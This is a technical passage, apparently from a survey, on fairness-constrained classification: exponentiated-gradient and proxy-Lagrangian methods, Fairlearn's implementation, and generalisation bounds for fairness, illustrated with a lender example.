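Both are linear in the probabilities, so choosing the best Q is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. Unfortunately it has one unknown for every classifier in the model class, and even a few features and 1,000 applicants allow a vast number of different linear classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues avoid listing them by forming the Lagrangian

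L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ·(γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

where γₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k and the Lagrange multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 is the price of violating it.

One player chooses Q to make L small, and the other chooses the multipliers to make L large. If Q breaks a constraint, the second player can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier. If Q meets every constraint, the second player can do no better than to set all the multipliers to zero, and L is just the error. The first player therefore does best by choosing the most accurate Q that meets the constraints.

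Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at B, a bound their algorithm needs. Because L is linear in Q and in λ, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first, and the game has a saddle point, which is a pair (Q, λ) from which neither player can gain by moving alone.

Suppose the lender has only two classifiers to choose from. Classifier A, the one already discussed, has an error rate of 0.188 and an approval rate in group b that is 0.098 below the overall rate. Classifier B has an error rate of 0.200 and an approval rate in group b that is 0.030 above the overall rate. If λ is the penalty per unit of shortfall in group b, then, leaving out the constant −λε, the penalised error is 0.188 + 0.098λ for A and 0.200 − 0.030λ for B.

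A and B have the same Lagrangian value at λ = 0.094, and so does every mixture of them. At a smaller λ the classifier player picks A, and at a larger one B, but the two classifiers break the limit of ε = 0.01 in opposite directions. The mixture that uses A for 31% of decisions and B for 69% has a shortfall of 0.01 and an error rate of 0.196. This mixture and λ = 0.094 form the saddle point. If the classifier player had to commit to a single classifier, there would be no saddle point, and play would cycle between A and B forever.

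### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

The algorithm finds an approximate saddle point by letting the two players respond to each other over many rounds. The user supplies the cap B, a tolerance ν for the quality of the solution and a step size η. Each constraint has a running total θₖ, which starts at zero. Round t then has five steps:

1. Set the multipliers: λₖ = B·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where the sum runs over all constraints.
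2. Train the classifier hₜ that minimises L at these multipliers.
3. Average the play so far. Q̂ gives each of h₁, …, hₜ the probability 1/t, and λ̂ is the average of the multipliers used up to now.
4. Test the gap. Compute how much the multiplier player could raise L by abandoning λ̂, and how much the classifier player could lower L by abandoning Q̂. If neither amount exceeds ν, stop and return Q̂.
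5. Update the totals: θₖ ← θₖ + η·(γₖ(hₜ) − cₖ).

With B = 10 and the lender's four constraints, every multiplier starts at 10/(1 + 4) = 2. The 1 in the denominator allows the multipliers to sum to less than the cap B. At the start, the penalty for approving group a too often equals the penalty for approving it too rarely, so the two cancel and the first classifier is the one that ordinary training would produce.

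If that is the lender's classifier, step 5 adds η times 0.032, −0.052, −0.108 and 0.088 to the four totals θₖ. The multiplier on the constraint against approving group b too rarely rises most. The method is called exponentiated gradient because adding to θₖ multiplies λₖ by an exponential factor before the rescaling.

In step 4, the multiplier player's best reply is easy to compute. It is zero if Q̂ meets every constraint, and otherwise it puts all of B on the most violated one. Computing the classifier player's best reply to λ̂ requires training another classifier, so a literal implementation trains two classifiers per round.

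The averages converge because exponentiated gradient is a no-regret method. Over many rounds, the multiplier player's average payoff is nearly as high as it would have been with the best fixed multipliers chosen in hindsight. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1996 that when one player uses a no-regret method and the other always replies optimally, their average play approaches a saddle point. The last classifier trained has no such guarantee, and in the two-classifier example it would always be A or B.

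### One round for demographic parity

Step 2 looks like a new kind of training problem, but it is cost-sensitive classification, in which each example carries its own cost for each possible prediction. The multipliers for "too high" and "too low" in a group only matter through their difference, so let λ_a and λ_b be those differences, which can be negative. Let p_a and p_b be the groups' shares of the data. For a person in group a, the costs are

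cost of predicting 0 = 1 if the person would repay, otherwise 0

cost of predicting 1 = (1 if the person would default, otherwise 0) + δ_a

where δ_a = λ_a/p_a − (λ_a + λ_b)

and the formula for group b is the same with the letters exchanged. The division by p_a reflects the fact that each member of a small group has a large effect on the group's rate. The second term is there because each approval also raises the overall rate with which both groups are compared.

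Take shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and multipliers of 0.1 and 0, which charge for approving group a above the overall rate. Then

δ_a = 0.1/0.7 − 0.1 = 0.043

δ_b = 0/0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1

Approving someone in group a costs 0.043 more than before, and approving someone in group b costs 0.1 less. An ordinary training routine expects one label and one weight per example, not two costs. The label becomes whichever prediction is cheaper, and the weight becomes the difference between the costs:

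| | Cost of predicting 0 | Cost of predicting 1 | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay (350) | 1 | 0.043 | 1 | 0.957 |
| Group a, would default (350) | 0 | 1.043 | 0 | 1.043 |
| Group b, would repay (120) | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group b, would default (180) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The lender's classifier approves 350 people in group a and 108 in group b, so the average adjustment per applicant is 0.35 × 0.043 − 0.108 × 0.1 = 0.0042. This equals the required penalty, which is the multiplier of 0.1 times group a's excess of 0.042.

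Logistic regression then minimises the weighted log loss

Σ Wᵢ·ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(xᵢ)))

where yᵢ is +1 for a training label of 1 and −1 for a training label of 0. A linear SVM minimises

Σ Wᵢ·max{0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)} + penalty on ‖w‖²

In scikit-learn, the standard Python library for such models, the user passes the weights to the usual training function. The group affects only the weights and labels, so it does not have to be one of the features.

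The effect resembles changing the approval threshold. Suppose the model sees the group and accurately estimates each person's probability of repaying. Approval then has the lower expected loss when that probability exceeds (1 + δ)/2, which is 0.52 in group a and 0.45 in group b. If the model does not see the group, it can only use the average of δ_a and δ_b among people with the same features. The threshold is 0.49 for someone whose features fit both groups equally well.

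Large multipliers can change the labels as well as the weights. With λ_a = 1.5 and λ_b = 0, δ_b is −1.5. Approving a person in group b who would default then has a cost of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is lower than the zero cost of rejecting them. The person therefore enters the training data labelled "approve", with a weight of 0.5.

For equalised odds, the adjustment also depends on the label. The formula divides by the share of people in each group-and-label cell and compares each cell with everyone who has the same label. A multiplier of 0.1 on group a's true positive rate raises the cost of approving its creditworthy members by 0.1/0.35 − 0.1/0.47 = 0.073. It lowers the cost of approving creditworthy people in group b by 0.1/0.47 = 0.213 and does not change the costs for people who would default.

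Logistic regression and SVMs minimise a smooth loss rather than the weighted number of mistakes, so in practice the classifier player's replies are only approximately optimal.

### How many rounds it takes

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact replies, the gap after t rounds is at most

B·ln(K + 1)/(η·t) + η·ρ²·B

where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier in the model class can miss a limit in either direction. More rounds shrink the first term, but only a smaller step size shrinks the second. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), each term is at most ν/2 after

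4·ρ²·B²·ln(K + 1)/ν²

rounds. For demographic parity ρ is at most 2, and K is twice the number of groups. Two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01 give 16 × 100 × ln 5/0.0001, or about 26 million rounds.

The bound of 26 million rounds is partly due to the loose value of ρ. With group shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and ε = 0.01, no classifier can exceed a limit by more than 0.71, and using this value for ρ reduces the bound to 3.2 million rounds. The number of constraints matters much less because the bound grows only logarithmically with it. Equalised odds has eight constraints instead of four, which raises the original bound from 26 million to only 35 million rounds.

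B is harder to choose. On the training data, the returned classifier's error is at most 2ν above that of the best Q that meets the constraints, and the classifier exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the excess could be as large as 0.102, and the lender's ordinary classifier exceeds its limit by less than that. Raising B to 100 would reduce the maximum excess to 0.010 but increase the bound on the number of rounds a hundredfold, to 2.6 billion.

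This guarantee is also pessimistic. The 1 in (1 + 2ν)/B is the largest reduction in error that breaking the constraints could produce. In the two-classifier example, breaking them reduces error by only 0.008, and the same derivation then limits the excess to 0.003 even with B = 10.

Practical implementations use far fewer rounds. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that includes the algorithm, stops after 50 by default. Its *exponentiated_gradient.py* sets B to 1/eps, and the default eps of 0.01 gives B = 100. The initial step size is 2/B = 0.02, about 1,600 times the theorem's value for B = 100, ν = 0.01 and ρ = 2. The program reduces the step size when the gap stops shrinking. Unless the user sets ν, the program makes it proportional to the standard error of the first classifier's error rate. For the lender's 188 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, this standard error is 0.012.

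After each round, the program also solves a small linear programme for the best mixture of the classifiers trained so far, and keeps that mixture if its gap is smaller than that of the plain average. In the lender's example, the program would find the 31:69 mixture as soon as it had trained both A and B, while averaging would approach it slowly. In the notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, one run made 29 calls to the base learner, with a maximum of 50. The theorem gives no guarantee after so few rounds, but the algorithm computes its gap as it runs, so a user can check how good the solution is.

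Since version 0.5.0, eps in Fairlearn has controlled only B, the cap on the multipliers. Lowering eps raises B, but a user who wants a fairer classifier has to set the permitted violation separately. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, the library covers demographic parity, equalised odds and equal rates of true positives, false positives or errors. It can also cap the average loss of each group.

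### Searching a grid of multipliers

Some lenders will not want to draw classifiers at random. For them, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a range of prices, training one classifier at each, and choosing the one with the preferred balance of error and violation. With two groups and demographic parity, the adjustments always satisfy

p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0

so δ_a alone determines δ_b. For the lender, δ_b = −2.33·δ_a, and ten values of δ_a need ten training runs.

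The idea works because every classifier in the saddle-point mixture is a best response to the same multipliers. Training with those multipliers can therefore return one of these classifiers, but not necessarily one that satisfies the fairness constraint. In the two-classifier example, a search finds only A and B, however many multiplier values it tries.

Each further group adds a dimension to the grid, or two for equalised odds. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, so trying ten values in each dimension would take 1,000 and 1,000,000 training runs respectively. Fairlearn has allowed more than two groups since version 0.4.6, but its default grid contains only ten points. Even two values in each of six dimensions would need 64. To choose among the resulting classifiers, Fairlearn's grid search minimises a weighted sum of error rate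 and violation. The default weights are equal, so a classifier with an error of 0.20 and a violation of 0.02 is chosen over one with 0.17 and 0.06.

Updating the multipliers from round to round avoids this growth. In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) considered people who are subject to many classification tasks, such as applications to several schools, and required every person to have nearly the same average error rate across those tasks. This requirement creates one constraint per person in the training data, which is far too many for a grid, but they could still solve the game with a number of training runs that grows only polynomially.

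### Relaxed constraints for one player only

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, wanted guarantees for ordinary gradient descent that didn't assume a perfect training routine. They noticed that gradient descent has to differentiate the constraints to update the model's weights, but only has to evaluate them to update the multipliers. This difference matters because rates have no useful gradient but can be computed by counting.

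In their proxy-Lagrangian, the classifier player therefore sees a relaxed version g̃ₖ of each constraint function, and the multiplier player sees the true gₖ, where gₖ ≤ 0 means that the classifier meets constraint k:

classifier player minimises λ₀·loss(w) + Σ λₖ·g̃ₖ(w)

multiplier player maximises Σ λₖ·gₖ(w)

All multipliers, including λ₀, are nonnegative and sum to 1. When the model violates a constraint, weight moves from λ₀ to that constraint. When the model satisfies every constraint with slack, weight moves back to λ₀ and training focuses on accuracy.

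This game combines the two approaches to fair training. The classifier player solves a smooth problem, as in constrained ERM, while the multipliers depend on the classifier's actual decisions, as in the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. When the base learner is logistic regression, their reduction has much the same structure in practice, since each classifier minimises a smooth weighted loss and the multipliers depend on the rates of its yes-or-no decisions.

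The relaxed gap must never be smaller than the true gap. The gap in mean scores that Donini and colleagues use does not meet this requirement, because it can be zero when the rates differ. Cotter and colleagues use the hinge. To limit μ_a − μ_b, one can replace each decision in group a with max{0, 1 + f(x)} and each decision in group b with 1 − max{0, 1 − f(x)}. The resulting gap is convex for a linear classifier and always at least as large as the true gap.

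The relaxed gap can also be much larger than the true gap. If everybody has a score of 1, the lender approves everybody and the true gap is 0, but the relaxed gap is 2 − 1 = 1. A method that used the relaxed gap for both players would keep penalising a classifier that already treats the groups equally. Cotter and colleagues trained linear models this way on the Adult data and got a test error of 15.5%, compared with 14.2% for the proxy-Lagrangian.

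Because the players optimise different functions, the game is no longer zero-sum, and finding an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is intractable in general. Cotter and colleagues use a weaker condition. The classifier player must do nearly as well as with the best single fixed model, and the multiplier player must have little swap regret, meaning it could not have gained much by following a rule of the form "whenever you put weight on constraint 1, put it on constraint 2 instead".

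They proved that the resulting randomised classifier nearly meets the true constraints, and that its loss is close to the loss of the best model that meets the relaxed constraints. In theory, the method is therefore no more accurate than relaxing the constraints for both players. Any advantage comes from the larger set of models that meet the true constraints.

If the gap is limited in both directions, the hinge makes even this guarantee empty for any tolerance below 1. The relaxed versions of μ_a − μ_b and μ_b − μ_a always add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. No model can then meet both limits, so the theorem compares the result with a model that does not exist. The algorithm can still find good classifiers, but this proof does not explain why.

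Cotter and colleagues also reduced the number of classifiers in the final mixture. A linear programme takes the models from all rounds and finds the mixture with the lowest loss that meets the constraints. This mixture needs at most one more model than the number of constraints at their limit. For demographic parity with two groups of unequal size, only one constraint can be at its limit, because the smaller group always has the larger deviation. The lender could therefore replace a list of hundreds of classifiers with two, choosing between them at random with fixed weights.

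### Several classes and several constraints

Many decisions have more than two outcomes, and often none of them is clearly the favourable one. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, require each class to be assigned at the same rate in every group. Their version of equalised odds requires this among people who share a true class. They also combine the two requirements into one set of constraints, called Combined Parity.

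With two groups and three classes, demographic parity needs 12 inequalities, equalised odds needs 36, and the two together need 48. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds is only about 2.4 times as large for 48 constraints as for four, if ρ stays the same.

Meeting both requirements at once can reduce accuracy as well as add computing time. If the lender satisfied equalised odds exactly, the gap in approval rates would equal the difference between the groups' shares of people who would repay, 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Limiting the approval gap to 0.02 would then keep the true positive rate within 0.2 of the false positive rate, so the classifier could barely separate good borrowers from bad ones. Combined constraints are therefore useful mainly when the tolerances are generous or the groups have similar shares of positive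 labels.

To train on several classes, Boubekraoui and colleagues give each example a list of numbers, one per class. The true class starts at +1 and the others at −1, and the multipliers then adjust each entry. The class with the largest positive entry becomes the training label, and the largest absolute value in the list becomes the example's weight. They built the method on Fairlearn's code and mainly used logistic regression as the base learner.

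With two classes, this step reduces to the original one. With three or more, it loses information because the training routine penalises every wrong class equally, even when the multipliers weight one wrong class much more heavily than another. The convergence theorem allows for imperfect replies by adding to the gap a term τ, the amount by which each trained classifier falls short of the best one. Running more rounds does not reduce τ.

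Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, keep a separate price for each wrong class. They first worked out what the best possible classifier would do if it knew the true probabilities. For demographic parity, it chooses the class i with the highest value of

P(class i | x) + Σ λ_{i,a}·(1 − P(group a | x)/p_a)

where the sum runs over the groups. With two classes this is the same adjustment that shifted the lender's thresholds above.

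Their method trains towards this rule with a modified cross-entropy (multiclass log loss) that sums weighted terms for all classes, rather than using only the term for the true class. The weights depend on the true class, the group and the current multipliers. Adding the same constant to every weight keeps them positive without changing which class ranks highest.

Zhang and colleagues proved that minimising this loss gives the classifier player's best reply if the model can represent every function of the features. Logistic regression cannot, because it is linear, so its reply is again only approximate.

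In each round, the algorithm takes a few gradient steps on the existing model instead of training a new one, measures the violations, and changes each multiplier in proportion. It then moves every multiplier towards zero by an amount that depends on the tolerance, so a constraint violated by less than the tolerance eventually adds no penalty. The bound on the number of rounds grows linearly with the number of constraints rather than logarithmically, so long lists of constraints require more rounds than with exponentiated gradient.

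For users who need a single classifier, Zhang and colleagues average the multipliers over all rounds and train once more with the multipliers fixed at those averages. This avoids the grid for any number of groups. The resulting classifier can still slightly exceed the limit, just as the lender's training run with a multiplier of 0.094 would return either A or B.

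## What has been proved about performance on new data

A classifier that treats the lender's past applicants equally may treat future applicants unequally, because the rates in a sample differ from those in the population. Donini and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues each proved a limit on how much worse fairness and accuracy can get on new data. Both proofs rely on uniform convergence, which means that if the set of models is not too rich, with high probability the average loss on n examples is close to the expected loss on new cases for every model in the set simultaneously. The largest difference between the two losses has a bound, D(n), which for linear classifiers with bounded weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

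### FERM's guarantee

Donini and colleagues compare two models. The first, f*, has the lowest expected loss of all models that are truly fair to within ε, that is, ε-fair on the whole population and not only on the sample. The second, f̂, solves the FERM problem on the training data, but with the tolerance loosened to

ε + D(n_a) + D(n_b)

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of positive examples in the two groups. Their Theorem 1 consists of two inequalities, which hold together with high probability:

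expected loss of f̂ ≤ expected loss of f* + 2·D(n)

true gap of f̂ ≤ ε + 2·(D(n_a) + D(n_b))

The D terms shrink to zero as the data grow, which is what makes FERM consistent.

The proof depends on the loosened tolerance. By uniform convergence, a model's gap on the training data differs from its true gap by at most D(n_a) + D(n_b), so every model whose true gap is at most ε, including f*, satisfies the loosened constraint. FERM picks the model with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the constraint, so the training loss of f̂ is no higher than that of f*. For each of these two models, the training loss and expected loss differ by at most D(n), which gives the first inequality. The second follows because the training gap of f̂ is at most the loosened tolerance, and its true gap can be larger by at most another D(n_a) + D(n_b).

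If D(n) were 1/√n, the lender's 350 and 120 positive examples would give a loosened tolerance of ε + 0.14 and a guaranteed gap of ε + 0.29. The lender's ordinary classifier has a gap in true positive rates of 0.05, so it would satisfy the loosened constraint unchanged.

A lender that must keep the true gap below ε would have to tighten the training tolerance instead, but it would then lose the accuracy guarantee, because f* may not satisfy the tighter constraint. Donini and colleagues set the tolerance to zero in most of their experiments to simplify tuning, so the first inequality does not apply to the classifiers they trained.

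### The guarantee for the reduction

Agarwal and colleagues compare the randomised classifier that their algorithm returns, Q̂, with Q*, the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the true constraints. They also loosen the limits on the training data to allow for sampling error. Let ν be the quality of the solution to the game and B the cap on the multipliers, as before. Their Theorem 2 bounds the error and each constraint k:

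error of Q̂ ≤ error of Q* + 2ν + (a term that shrinks like 1/√n)

excess over limit k ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B + Σⱼ |M_kj|·(a term that shrinks like 1/√nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of training examples that average j is taken over, and M_kj is that average's coefficient in the constraint. Demographic parity compares a group's rate with the overall rate, so its sum has one term for the group and one for the whole dataset.

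The terms in ν and B already apply on the training data, and the others come from having a finite sample. In Theorem 3, ν is proportional to 1/√n and B to √n, which makes both kinds of error shrink at the same rate. The bound on the number of rounds then grows as n², so ten times as much data could require a hundred times as many rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues also give explicit constants. The sampling error in a rate estimated from nⱼ examples is at most

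2R + 2/√nⱼ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2nⱼ))

where δ is the probability that this bound fails. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the set of classifiers can fit random labels on nⱼ examples. For demographic parity, one adds this quantity for the group to the same quantity for the whole dataset, and the true violation can exceed the limit by twice the sum.

With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows the lender's group b to exceed its limit by as much as 0.65, even if R were zero and the game were solved perfectly. The largest deviation any classifier could produce for group b is 0.7, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at this sample size. Reducing the possible excess to 0.05 would take about 168,000 applicants. The theorem is useful for showing how the errors shrink, but a lender could not use it to certify that a classifier meets its limits.

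### The smallest cell

In both theorems, the accuracy term depends on the size of the whole dataset, while the fairness term depends on the number of examples in each cell that the constraint compares. If 200 of 10,000 examples are positive cases from one group, then, ignoring constants, the accuracy term is 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and the fairness term for that group is 1/√200 ≈ 0.07. Reducing the fairness term to 0.01 would require 10,000 positive cases from that group, which means 500,000 examples in total if the proportions stay the same.

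The relevant cell depends on the definition of fairness. For demographic parity, the lender's smallest cell is the 300 applicants in group b. For equal opportunity, it is the 120 of those applicants who would repay. Equalised odds adds the 180 who would default, so it has more rates to estimate, but its smallest cell is still the 120 who would repay.

Better proofs could improve the constants but not remove the dependence on small cells. Even if the lender had fixed its classifier before anyone collected the data, making overfitting impossible, the gap of 0.05 in its true positive rates would still have a standard error of 0.045. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and with a gap of 0.14.

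An outside auditor has the same difficulty, so *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the data needed to audit demographic parity by the size of the smaller group's sample. In its bound, the number of people required from each group grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error of the audit. Halving ε takes four times as many people from the smaller group, and extra data from the larger group cannot make up for a shortage.

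### What the theorems assume about the solver

FERM's theorem holds for any loss with uniform convergence. It covers the gap in mean scores if the constraint uses the linear loss, and the gap in true positive rates if it uses the 0–1 loss. In the second case, however, f̂ must solve the 0–1 problem, which is intractable. Donini and colleagues solve the convex version instead, and only their separate bound on the DEO connects that version to the true positive rates.

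The reduction works with the rates themselves, but its theorem assumes that every call to the training routine returns the classifier with the lowest weighted 0–1 error. Logistic regression and linear SVMs only approximate that classifier. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees in their experiments, so the theorem does not strictly apply to their results.

The stopping test also depends on this assumption. If the training routine does not find the best reply, the algorithm underestimates how much the classifier player could still gain, and it can stop while the true gap is larger than ν.

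Both approaches therefore depend on solving an intractable problem. FERM would have to solve it once, under a constraint, and the reduction would have to solve a weighted version in each round. However, part of each guarantee does not depend on the solver, because uniform convergence applies to every classifier in the set and to every mixture of them. If a lender trains a logistic regression by either method and measures a gap of 0.02 in true positive rates on the training data, the true gap is at most 0.02 plus the sampling terms. But the lender has no assurance that training will reach a gap of 0.02, or that the result will be nearly as accurate as the best fair classifier.

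Zhang and colleagues analysed a reduction with imperfect training. Suppose that in round t the trained classifier falls short of the best reply by νₜ. After T rounds, the gap in the game is at most

average of the νₜ + u·B·√(K/T)

where K is the number of constraints and u is the largest violation that any classifier can produce plus the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues bound performance on new data in much the same form as Agarwal and colleagues, with a sampling term for each group and another for estimating quantities such as the groups' shares of the population. A gap of ρ in the game adds 2ρ to the error bound and 2ρ/B to the fairness bound. With B = 10, for example, a gap of 0.05 adds 0.10 to the error bound and 0.01 to the fairness bound. Imperfect training thus weakens the accuracy guarantee much more than the fairness guarantee, although a larger B also permits larger penalties, which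 can widen the gap.

For logistic regression, νₜ is hard to compute because doing so requires knowing the lowest weighted 0–1 error. The theorem shows how imperfect training affects the result but doesn't give a figure for a particular dataset.

### Fairness that fails on the test data

The bounds allow a large difference between training and test results, and some experiments have found one. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained deep networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with groups defined by gender. The difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for the error rate.

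Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found the same problem in neural networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending. They compared plain ERM with three methods that penalise unfairness during training. All four were less fair on the test data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. With some of the penalties, this gap was larger than with plain ERM, in certain cases twice as large. Training can reduce a fairness penalty by fitting the network to chance patterns in a small group's sample.

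Laakom and colleagues also proved a bound on the average difference for demographic parity. It depends on how much information the learned weights contain about the training features and groups, and on the factor

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For a given total, this factor is smallest when the groups are equal. With 9,800 people in one group and 200 in the other, it is about 13 times as large as with 5,000 in each. They believed this was the first bound to link the difference explicitly to group imbalance, but the bounds of Donini and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues already contained group sizes. The sum of the terms 1/√n for the two groups, as in those older bounds, is only about three times as large in the unbalanced case. The newer bound's advantage is that it reflects the training algorithm: a method whose weights depend less on the particular sample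 gets a better guarantee, even if the set of possible models is very rich.

### Separate data for the two players

Both players in the game normally use the same training data. A flexible model can then meet the constraints by overfitting that data, and the multiplier player cannot detect this. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) therefore split the data in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. The classifier player trains on one part, and the multiplier player measures violations on the other. Woodworth and colleagues had earlier used a similar split for equalised odds, training a model on one part and a simple correction on the other.

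The held-out data can influence the model only through the multipliers, of which there are few. In the proof, Cotter and colleagues restrict the multipliers to a finite grid. A deterministic training routine returns one model for each grid point, and it chooses that model without seeing the held-out data. The result is a finite list of models fixed in advance, for which a standard bound applies. With m constraints and n' held-out examples, the difference between held-out and true violations is at most

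r·√((m·ln(10s/ε) + ln(2m/δ))/(2n'))

Here r is the range of values that one example can contribute to a constraint, s is the largest absolute loss, ε is the accuracy of the optimisation, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound does not depend on the model's complexity, so it is the same for a linear classifier and a huge neural network. The theorem also allows the training routine to miss the lowest loss by a fixed amount, which adds to the loss bound but not to this bound. A second version of the algorithm uses gradient descent, and its proof requires strongly convex losses.

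With four constraints, 5,000 held-out examples, r = s = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.06. It is much looser for small groups. Cotter and colleagues write a group's rate as an average over everyone, weighting each member of the relevant cell by 1/p, where p is the cell's share of the data. For a cell with 2% of the data, r is about 50 and the bound rises to nearly 3, which is too large to be informative about a rate between 0 and 1. Applying the same argument to only the cell's 100 held-out members gives a bound of about 0.41.

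They tested the idea with simplified algorithms that the theorems do not cover, averaging over 100 runs. The comparison method gave all the training data to both players. The violations below are the largest amounts by which a constraint exceeded its limit on the test data:

| Data and model | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
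| Communities and Crime, linear | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business records, lattice | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult, neural network | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

A negative number means the classifier met every constraint by a margin. The split helped on three of the four datasets but raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, partly because the model had only half the data to learn from. It made almost no difference on the business records, where the task was to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same firm. The neural networks were made larger than necessary so that they would overfit.

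The linear result is the most relevant to SVMs and logistic regression. The linear model used 140 features and 1,459 training examples to predict which communities have high crime rates, with a constraint on the false positive rate of each of eight groups. With shared data, it met every constraint in training but exceeded one by 0.022 on average in testing. A linear model can therefore overfit a fairness constraint when there are many features and few examples. Without constraints the violation was 0.300, so even the shared-data method removed most of it.

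### Larger margins for small groups

Deng and colleagues keep all the data together and change the loss. Their method, FIFA, uses a larger margin for small groups, where the margin is how far the correct class's score exceeds that of any other class. They do this because a boundary that passes close to the few known members of a small group is likely to misclassify new ones.

They proved a bound on test error plus α times the gaps in equalised odds, where α sets the importance of fairness. In the bound, the contribution of class i is proportional to sᵢ/γᵢ, where γᵢ is the margin of that class and

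sᵢ = 1/√nᵢ + α·Σ 1/√nᵢ,ₐ

The first term contains the number of examples in the class, and the sum runs over the groups in that class. If the two classes' margins must add up to a fixed total, the bound is lowest when each γᵢ is proportional to √sᵢ. For the lender with α = 1, this gives creditworthy applicants a margin about 5% larger than defaulters get. The smaller group within each class gets an additional margin, which the user has to tune. During training, FIFA subtracts the required margin from the score of the correct class before computing the loss. The trained classifier can make decisions without the group as an input.

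Deng and colleagues added these margins to the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. With a tolerance of 0.01 for equalised odds, the violations were:

| Data and training method | Loss | Training violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, deep network, grid search | ordinary | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| CelebA, deep network, grid search | FIFA | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Adult, logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | ordinary | 6.8% | 6.7% |
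| Adult, logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | FIFA | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Dutch census, logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | ordinary | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Dutch census, logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | FIFA | 3.7% | 4.4% |

The deep network with the ordinary loss had three times as much unfairness in testing as in training, and FIFA removed most of it. The logistic regressions barely overfitted. On Adult, the ordinary method was as unfair in training as in testing, so FIFA's lower test violation cannot come from closing a gap between them. Much of the problem there was that training had not brought the violation near the tolerance. The theory behind FIFA also assumes that the model classifies every training example correctly, which a logistic regression on Adult does not do.

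The way Deng and colleagues chose which results to report also favours FIFA. For each method, they report the settings that gave the lowest combined error and unfairness on the test data, and FIFA has several more settings to tune than the ordinary loss. The improvement on CelebA is large enough to be convincing anyway, but the improvement on Adult is less certain.

### Training on the bound itself

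Most guarantees of this kind only describe a classifier after training, but *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) uses its bound during training. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the performance of a distribution over classifiers, with a penalty that grows with its distance from a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The paper extends these bounds to fairness measures that are differences between two risks, such as demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

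The resulting algorithm is self-bounding, meaning that it uses the bound to train a classifier and returns the classifier with a guarantee. A lender could then choose between classifiers by their guarantees for new applicants instead of their gaps on past ones. But with only 120 creditworthy applicants in group b, even the best available guarantee would leave considerable uncertainty about that group's true positive rate.

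## When a relaxed constraint is met but the classifier is unfair

FERM limits the gap between groups in mean scores. This gap can differ from the gap in decisions, and more data does not remove the difference. Donini and colleagues bounded the difference and found it small on their datasets, but Lohaus and colleagues showed that it can be large.

### Proposition 1

Let sign(f(x)) be +1 for an approved applicant and −1 for a rejected one, and let m_a be the average of sign(f(x)) − f(x) over the creditworthy members of group a, with m_b the same for group b. Proposition 1 of Donini and colleagues states that

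DEO ≤ relaxed gap + ½·(|m_a| + |m_b|)

where the relaxed gap is half the gap in mean scores. The proof is short. A group's true positive rate is (1 + its average sign)/2, so the gap in true positive rates is half the gap in average signs. If one keeps track of which group is ahead, the true and relaxed gaps differ by exactly ½·(m_a − m_b), which is never larger in size than the extra term. The bound is therefore loose when both groups' scores depart from ±1 in the same way.

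The proposition also includes the claim that the error rate is at most the average hinge loss. This holds for the usual hinge loss but not for the halved version that Donini and colleagues define. A creditworthy applicant with a score of −0.1 counts as one error, but their halved loss is 0.55.

To defend the relaxation, Donini and colleagues computed the extra term for their trained classifiers and reported that it was of order 0.01, with values from 0.02 to 0.06 and the highest on Adult. An ordinary linear SVM had a DEO of about 0.10 on Adult, so a guarantee of 0.06 would still allow more than half of the original gap. With the linear constraint, the measured DEO was only 0.01, much better than the bound guaranteed.

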